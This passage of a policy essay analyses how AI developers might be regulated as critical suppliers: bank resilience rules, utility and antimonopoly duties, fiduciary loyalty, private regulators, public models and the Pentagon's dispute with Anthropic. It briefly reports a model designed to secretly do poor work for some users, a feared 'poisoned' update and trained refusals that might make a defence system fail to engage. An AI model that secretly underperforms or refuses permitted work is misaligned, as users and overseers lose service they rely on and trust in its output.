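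For this bank, a useful plan would name a second model and test it every few months on, say, 2,000 old disputes whose correct outcome is known. The second model should not depend on the same cloud company as the first. A bank that used Claude through Google Cloud and kept Gemini in reserve could lose both at once. If 30 banks all choose the same fallback, they may also overload it on the day they need it.

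**The model becomes unavailable.** If the model is down for a full day and the bank has no fallback, staff handle 800 disputes and 1,200 pile up. Once the model returns, staff can clear only 200 extra cases a day, so customers would face delays for another six days.

The bank must judge whether the incident is "major" from factors such as the customers affected, the length of the outage and the cost. If it is, the bank must send a first report within four hours of that judgement and within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, then a second within 72 hours of the first, according to Springlex's *Time limits for the initial notification* (2025). If the bank notices the outage at 9 a.m. on Monday and classifies it as major at 1 p.m., the first report is due by 5 p.m. that day. The bank sends a final report once it has established the cause.

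The bank must also tell customers without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests. California's SB 53 and the EU's code for AI developers have no such requirement. The supervisor passes details to EU authorities, which can alert supervisors in other countries, who can then warn their own banks.

The developer must help the bank deal with the incident, free or at a price agreed in advance, but the bank must still report it. South Korea's 2026 guidelines for AI in finance also make the financial firm responsible for reporting, which fits the pattern Schwab and colleagues found in their survey. A bank knows best how many of its customers an outage has hurt, but it may not know why the model failed. As a result, 50 banks could each file a report about the same fault, which only the developer can explain.

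**The model gets worse.** Now suppose the developer updates the model, and the new version answers every request on time but judges some disputes badly. Of the 1,400 cases it decides each day, 1,000 are valid claims. The old version rejected 2% of these and the new one rejects 5%, so the number of customers wrongly refused a refund rises from 20 a day to 50.

The bank's screens would not show this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the bank would need to recheck about 590 valid claims from before the update and as many from after it. If staff find and recheck 20 a day, that takes about two months, during which the new version wrongly rejects roughly 1,800 more customers than the old one would have. Complaints might reveal the problem sooner if the bank compares their dates with the date of the update.

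DORA requires a bank's exit plans to cover "a deterioration of the quality" of a service, and lets the bank leave a contract if circumstances could change how well the service performs. But the developer has to warn the bank only about developments that could affect the *agreed* service levels. If those levels cover only speed and availability, as is common in software contracts, the developer may have no duty to mention the update.

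The rules on incident reports probably would not help either. A reportable technology incident has to compromise the security of the bank's systems, and here nobody has broken in and nothing has crashed. Payments are a partial exception, because a payment incident can count "whether ICT-related or not" if it harms the service. A wave of wrongly rejected claims might therefore be reportable, if dispute handling counts as part of the payment service and the harm is serious enough. It would not matter that the developer planned the update, because the definition only requires that the bank did not plan it. If the same model had become worse at scoring loan applications, the payments rule would not apply.

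The bank could close much of this gap in its contract. It could agree with the developer on a set of past disputes for testing the model, a maximum error rate and two weeks' notice of any change to the model, its filters or its settings. DORA's call for "quantitative and qualitative" targets allows such terms. Developers may refuse to guarantee accuracy when the bank wrote the instructions, and that is fair because bad instructions could cause the same errors. They have less reason to refuse notice of changes, which would let the bank run the test itself.

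### Could hospitals, schools and public offices use the same rules?

The method would suit hospitals best. A hospital group could record which of its work depends on each model, and a health regulator could combine those records to find the suppliers that many hospitals share. The regulator would need to replace DORA's financial measures. Instead of clients' total assets, it could look at how many patients would wait longer for urgent care if the model stopped working, and how soon the delay would become dangerous.

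But banks have money, lawyers and supervisors who already inspect them, and most schools have none of these. If 10,000 schools each spent a week writing an exit plan, the work would take roughly 200 years of working time and produce nearly identical documents. An education ministry could negotiate one contract, test one fallback and send every school the same short instructions. DORA already sets lighter requirements for very small firms, and a school can usually manage without a chatbot for a day. The bigger risk to schools is an unannounced change that makes a tutoring model give pupils wrong explanations, so notice of changes and regular testing would help them more than continuity rules.

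A benefits office can fall back on its own staff only if it has kept enough of them. An office that has cut its claims team from 50 people to 10 since it adopted a model can't return to manual work the next morning, even if that is its exit plan. The best test would be to switch the model off for a day and count how many claims the office still decides. Governments could require this test through their own budgets and contracts, without waiting for a law that designates the developer as a critical supplier.

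If each sector had its own regime, a developer could have to answer similar questions from a bank supervisor, a health regulator and an education ministry, each of which would see only part of the developer's work. HM Treasury says UK oversight covers only the services a supplier provides to the financial sector. A developer could therefore offer banks a stable version of a model and plenty of notice of changes, while changing the hospitals' version without warning. In the EU, the overseer must try to avoid disrupting customers outside finance, but has no mandate to improve their service.

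A single body could examine the developer on behalf of every sector and pass on warnings, while each sector's regulator decided what fallback its institutions needed. Hospitals could also adopt shared testing by running the same set of medical questions after each update. By pooling their results, 50 hospitals could notice within days that a model had become slightly worse at spotting dangerous drug combinations, while one hospital alone might need months.

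## Utility duties and other public-interest proposals

Bank supervisors oversee a technology company only on behalf of the financial sector, but utility law can protect everyone who depends on a business, whatever they use it for. American courts and legislatures developed utility law for grain warehouses, railways and telephone companies, and some legal scholars now want to apply it to AI. Other proposals would give developers a duty of loyalty to their users, put private regulators in charge, or have the public build its own models.

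### From grain elevators to AI models

In the 1870s much of the Midwest's grain passed through Chicago on its way east, and merchants stored it there in 14 warehouses called elevators. The nine firms that ran them agreed on prices. Illinois set a maximum charge. The owners of one elevator challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). The court reasoned that a business this important to the public was "affected with a public interest", so its owners had to accept some public control.

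It mattered that farmers and merchants could hardly avoid dealing with one of the nine firms, even though no single firm had a monopoly.

US law came to ask five things of businesses like these, though not every industry had all five duties. *From Private Bads to Public Goods* argues that Facebook, Google and Amazon are essential infrastructure too, and that governments should regulate them as public utilities. For an AI developer, the five duties might look like this:

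| Traditional duty | What it could require of an AI developer | What happens now |
|---|---|---|
| Serve all comers | Accept any customer who pays and follows published rules, and justify each refusal | Developers decide whom to suspend and review their own decisions |
| Treat like customers alike | Offer similar customers, including rivals, the same model, price and notice | Anthropic bans customers from using Claude to build competing models |
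| Charge reasonable prices | Justify large price rises to a regulator | Developers set their own prices |
| Publish terms before changing them | List changes to the model, its filters and its settings in a public register | Developers announce retirements but often not behaviour changes |
| Seek leave before ending a service | Get a regulator's approval before retiring a widely used model | Developers decide, with anything from no notice to about six months |

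A common carrier is a business, such as a railway, that carries goods, people or messages for anyone who pays. *AEI's Should Platforms Be Treated as Common Carriers?* explains that such a business usually needs just cause to discriminate between customers. An AI company under the same duty could still refuse some customers, such as fraudsters, but it would have to give its reasons to someone who could overrule it. That would have helped the software developer in Kazakhstan who lost access to OpenAI's API and says the company never named the rule involved.

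From 1906, American railways had to give 30 days' notice before changing a published rate. A register of changes to AI models would need to cover behaviour as well as prices, because a customer who still pays $20 a month after a model becomes less careful gets less for the money.

Since 1943, US telephone companies have needed federal permission to cut off service to a community. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to tell a regulator, before retiring GPT-4o, which users still relied on it and whether the newer models were a fair substitute. The regulator would probably have approved the retirement, since few people still chose the model, but it could have required more than the 15 days' notice OpenAI gave. However, developers may release fewer models if they can't be sure of being allowed to retire them.

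Of the utility duties, price control suits AI least well, because whether a price has risen depends on the unit used to measure it. If a new model costs twice as much per token but needs a third as many tokens for the same job, the price per token has doubled but the job costs a third less.

### Opening up the AI supply chain

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, apply this tradition to four layers of the industry: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few firms dominate some layers, and several operate in more than one, so they can favour their own products over those of customers who compete with them. Narechania and Sitaraman would rather set rules in advance than rely on antitrust lawsuits, which take years, deal with one company at a time and have become hard to win. They propose several tools:

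- **Separation** would stop a company from running two linked businesses. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. A similar rule could separate cloud computing from models and applications.
- **Equal access** would let a company run both businesses but make it treat outside customers as well as its own products. Developers would publish uniform prices and accept all customers, with limited exceptions.
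- **Interoperability** would make switching easier. With a common API, a business could send its requests to Google's model instead of OpenAI's without rewriting its software.
- **Public options and cooperatives** would add competitors that the state or the users own.

Under an equal-access duty, a regulator would have had to decide whether Anthropic's safety reasons justified Claude Fable 5's restriction on AI development, which treated rivals worse than the company's own staff. The regulator would still have faced this hard question after Anthropic made the restriction visible.

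A common API would help deployers switch models less than number portability helped phone users switch carriers. A call sounds much the same on any network, but models behave differently, so a bank that switched would still have to repeat its tests.

The proposal is mainly about markets, so it offers little on incident reports or audits of a model's behaviour. Regulators would check prices and access, and businesses could complain about unfair treatment. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that businesses may be afraid to report a platform they depend on. This is one reason they prefer separation, which bars a company from owning certain businesses. It is easier to see that a company owns a forbidden business than to prove it gave a customer worse service.

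Opponents say that such rules would slow innovation. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that dominant firms can slow it too, because investors avoid start-ups that those firms could copy or crush. They point out that internet applications flourished under rules that stopped network owners from favouring their own services. That is a good argument for equal access to cloud computing, but it does not show that forcing Google to sell its cloud business or stop making models would improve either the cloud service or the models.

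Free speech is another obstacle. In *Why Social Media Platforms are not Common Carriers*, Bhagwat (2022) criticises the comparison behind Florida's law treating social networks like common carriers. AI developers could argue that a model's answers are their own speech and that the state cannot dictate them. US courts have not settled how far free speech protection extends to those answers. The argument would be a stronger defence against a rule on what a model must say than against a duty to announce changes.

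### A duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, bases his proposal on trust rather than market power. Doctors and lawyers know more than their clients and learn their secrets, so the law makes them fiduciaries, who must act carefully, keep confidences and not betray a client for their own gain. Balkin would place similar but narrower duties on online companies that hold people's personal information, and he calls these companies "information fiduciaries". The idea suits ChatGPT well, because people tell it about their illnesses, debts and marriages and ask for advice.

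A duty of loyalty would rule out some of the conduct described in earlier sections. A lawyer can refuse a case but can't accept it and secretly do poor work, which is close to what Anthropic designed Fable 5 to do for some users. A loyal developer would also have to tell users if it changed a setting to save money and the change gave them worse answers. It would find it harder to defend an update that flattered people to keep them coming back, although OpenAI did not set out to do that in April 2025.

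Fiduciary law gives some guidance on the other duties. US lawyers must tell a current client about a serious mistake, and a comparable rule would require a developer to warn people who received a faulty medical answer. Lawyers who drop a client must also usually give reasonable notice and return the client's papers. A similar rule would let suspended ChatGPT users export their saved conversations. But a dropped client has no general right to get the lawyer back, so a duty of loyalty would give suspended users little basis for an appeal. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, Balkin separately criticises social media companies for governing their users without due process or transparency.

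Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the theory in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that company directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and that a business funded by targeted advertising makes money from conduct that loyalty to users would forbid. They also feared that a vague promise of loyalty would distract lawmakers from reducing the companies' power. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so a legal duty to users would take priority over shareholders' wish for more revenue.

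Balkin's reply answers the point about directors, but the conflict over advertising remains. OpenAI now shows ads in ChatGPT, and a judge enforcing a duty of loyalty would have to decide when an answer served the advertiser more than the user. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh other interests alongside those of shareholders, but users can't sue to enforce that requirement. A duty of loyalty also wouldn't protect a job applicant whose CV an employer puts through a model, because the applicant is not the developer's client.

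In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan suggests a way for courts to protect people without creating a new kind of fiduciary. If a model behaved much as a criminal or serious wrongdoer would, an injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof of what the developer had done wrong. This would help because the developer usually has the evidence. But Ramakrishnan warns that relying on lawsuits alone discourages companies from looking for dangers, since whatever they find may help the next person who sues. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

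### Private regulators with public targets

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators to oversee AI developers. A government would set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods of achieving those results. The government would check their results and could withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to meet its requirements.

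The scheme is strongest on audits, because the regulator would monitor a developer continuously instead of visiting once a year. The regulator would also need incident reports to show that it was meeting its targets. Notice and appeals would depend on what the government required. For example, the government could require that no more than 1% of suspensions be mistaken and have someone check a random sample each year. California's SB 813, by contrast, does not require developers to hire an auditor.

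Developers could choose the most lenient regulator, which would give regulators an incentive to be lax. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. To address this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise the regulators and have the power to shut down a lax one.

That answer works better for common harms than for rare ones. If a target covered dangerous advice about medicines, testers could ask each model 100,000 questions and see within days which regulators were failing. But suppose careful supervision keeps the chance of a disaster at 1% a year and lax supervision lets it rise to 2%. The lax regulator would have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster (0.98¹⁰), compared with 90% for the careful one. A disaster might happen before the government could tell which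 regulator was lax.

The scheme would also need new legislation in the US. Perez notes that the section on advanced models in a June 2026 executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models. The scheme would license regulators rather than models, but the order gives nobody the power to make developers hire those regulators.

### Publicly owned models

The Public AI Network (2024), which promotes publicly owned AI, argues that regulation lets a society slow AI development but not direct it. It notes that technology companies sometimes withdraw a product from a market rather than accept its rules. It wants public investment in computing power, data and models, including public utilities that would run a whole AI service. The service would be free or sold at cost, the public would have ultimate control over its development, and permanent funding would keep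 it from being privatized.

Public control could cover all four duties, but the proposal leaves most of the details open. Auditing would be easiest if the public body published its model's weights and training data. Swiss public universities did much of this in September 2025 with Apertus, publishing the model's weights and training methods and documenting its data. A public provider could also promise to keep an old model available, which would have appealed to GPT-4o's users. Government agencies, unlike private companies, generally have to follow fair procedures when they cut someone off. The proposal's general principles do not include a system for reporting incidents.

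A public model that matched the best private ones would cost a great deal. An article that Ramakrishnan cites put the large US technology companies' AI spending for 2026 at more than $700 billion. A much worse public service would attract few users and put little pressure on private ones, but a public service could be useful without being the best. A school that needed a reliable tutor, or a hospital that needed a fallback, could use a cheaper model that was good enough and did not change without warning. Narechania and Sitaraman also support a public option for cloud computing, but they warn that a government that only rents computers from the dominant companies would strengthen those companies.

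Government control has its own dangers. A ministry that ran the most popular model could tilt its answers before an election or search people's conversations. It could also use the model for purposes that a private developer might refuse. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, recently fought Anthropic over uses that the company refused to allow.

### The Pentagon and the right to refuse

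US defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began. The Pentagon had special versions called Claude Gov, under terms that were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. The terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law.

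On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

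Whether a duty to serve would have settled the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon depends on whether the duty covers customers or uses. A railway that must carry every passenger can still ban explosives. Anthropic was willing to serve the Pentagon and gave it more freedom than ordinary customers, so it would have met a duty to accept all customers and treat them alike. A duty to allow every lawful use would have forced it to drop both of its limits on use. That duty would also have stopped a developer from refusing a company that wanted a chatbot to pressure elderly customers as hard as the law allowed.

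Hegseth argued that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. That is a serious concern if the military has no other supplier, but he told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one. A better rule would let developers refuse a use if they published the limit in advance, applied it to everyone and had a reason connected with safety or serious harm. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would easily meet these conditions. Its limit on surveillance is more debatable because it rests partly on a view about what the law ought to forbid.

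### Can the developer change the customer's model?

The Pentagon also said it feared losing control of Claude. A memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence for this. Once the Pentagon or its contractor had a copy of Claude, Anthropic could not access it, change it, shut it down or see what people typed into it. A new version had to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each version first. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. Lin replied that many other suppliers could also try to slip something harmful into an update, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would.

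On 27 August she ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing, and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. She noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. She said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

A month later, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He reasoned that because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training,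 the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety limits. *CCIA's D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities (2026)*, from a technology trade association, also criticises the ruling and the uncertainty it creates for contractors.

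The two courts were applying different laws, so both rulings can stand. They also focused on different concerns. Lin was right that Anthropic could not tamper with a copy it could not reach, but a refusal learned in training stays in the weights wherever the copy runs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. Testing can reveal many such refusals in advance, though perhaps not one that appears only in an unusual battle.

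Customers therefore need a copy of the model that stays the same and a clear account of what the developer has trained it to refuse. The Pentagon already had a fixed copy and ran its own tests before each replacement. An ordinary API customer who asks for a dated snapshot still depends on filters, routing and software that the developer can change at any time. A hospital group with the Pentagon's arrangement could have avoided the server faults of August 2025, but it would have needed to protect the weights from theft and wait longer for improvements.

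### What the dispute did to people who relied on Claude

The government's orders gave many users almost no notice. Within days, the Treasury and several other civilian agencies had cut off Claude. The health department told staff on 2 March to identify what depended on it and look for alternatives, but the Pentagon allowed itself up to six months. A rule that a supplier must seek permission before ending a service would not have helped the civilian staff, because their own government ended it.

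In April, the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to pause the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's view that the harm was a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company. That description left out contractors who had built Claude into their own products.

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic immediately and then gave it 30 days to appeal, a procedure Anthropic complained about. Anthropic and OpenAI often treat customers in much the same way, suspending an account first and reviewing the decision themselves. The constitutional right to a hearing applies only to governments, but the reasons for it are similar when someone's business depends on a company's decision. Public Knowledge's *Even Under Kind Masters* (2021) recommends due process protections for users of dominant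 platforms as a first step, alongside stronger antitrust enforcement.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling rejects the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the September ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor (*The Vanguard USA's Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

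### Are AI models natural monopolies?

The case for utility duties is strongest when customers have nowhere else to go. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. If C is the total cost of producing a given amount, then for any way of dividing the output Q into q₁ and q₂,

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂).

Water pipes are a standard example of a natural monopoly, because a second set under the same street would double the cost without delivering more water. Models resemble pipes in that training costs a great deal, but the developer pays for it only once, however many people use the model.

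If training a model costs $5 billion and the model lasts a year, the training cost is about 30 cents per million tokens when spread over Google's API traffic of 32 billion tokens a minute. At OpenAI's 15 billion a minute, it is about 63 cents. A newcomer with 1% of OpenAI's traffic would have to recover $63 per million tokens. A single giant would have the lowest cost per token, but two can afford to compete, while a small company that trains its own model from scratch has little chance. On these figures, the market looks more like a natural oligopoly, with room for a few large firms, than a natural monopoly. *Key Legal Insights from Professor Tejas Narechania*, a summary of an interview, raises both possibilities.

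Open-weight models lower the barrier to entry, because a newcomer can download one and avoid most of the training cost. Narechania and Sitaraman doubted in 2024 that this would be enough. They argued that open models still need chips and cloud services from a few companies, and that a dominant firm can use openness to strengthen its own position, as Google did with Android. They also expected open models to fall behind quickly.

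That prediction looked weaker after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones at a fraction of the cost. A few months later, Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* described the model layer as "more competitive" than chips or cloud computing, though even its newer firms have enormous resources. The strong growth of both ChatGPT and Gemini since then also suggests that no company has the market to itself.

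Price control and a general duty to serve are hard to justify for models today, because a customer whom OpenAI turns away can usually try Google. The case is stronger for chips and cloud computing, which every developer needs. Competition has given customers a choice of models, but it has done less to improve the terms they get. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic generally promises advance notice of behaviour changes, and even in a competitive market a deployer can't react to a change it doesn't know about.

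### Would regulation protect today's leaders?

According to Sitaraman, US vice-president JD Vance argued at a 2025 AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation keeps new companies out. This worry has some historical support, since the board that regulated American airlines from 1938 admitted no new major carrier in about 40 years. A rule that cost every AI developer €10 million a year would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with €20 billion in annual sales, but 50% of the revenue of a company with €20 million.

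Whether a rule favours established companies depends on what triggers it. Requiring every developer to get a licence before selling a model would favour companies that already have lawyers and customers. A duty to announce model changes would affect the leading companies but not newcomers if it applied only to developers whose models served, say, 50 million users or a set number of hospitals. Requiring equal access and a common API could even help newcomers win customers. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that making developers screen or license their users could raise barriers to entry, but they also warn against waiting, because by the time the harms are obvious, the leading companies may be powerful enough to block any rule they dislike.

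### The four proposals compared

The proposals differ most on audits and appeals, and none sets out a full system for reporting incidents. Some entries in the table are inferences about what a proposal would imply for AI, not explicit parts of it.

| Proposal | Audit | Notice | Incident reports | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility and antimonopoly rules | A regulator checks prices and access, but not the model's behaviour | Developers publish prices; lawmakers would have to add behaviour changes | No specific duty | Businesses can complain to a regulator about unfair treatment |
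| Duties of loyalty | No regular audit; evidence comes out in lawsuits | Developers disclose changes that work against users | Developers tell affected users about serious mistakes | Users can sue, but have no general right to get an account back |
| Licensed private regulators | A licensed regulator, which the developer hires, checks it continuously | Only if the government or the regulator requires it | Regulators collect the data they need to show results | Only if the government sets a target for wrongful suspensions |
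| Publicly owned models | Anyone can examine the model if its weights and data are public | The public controls changes and can keep old versions running | No specific duty | The public body must generally follow fair procedures |
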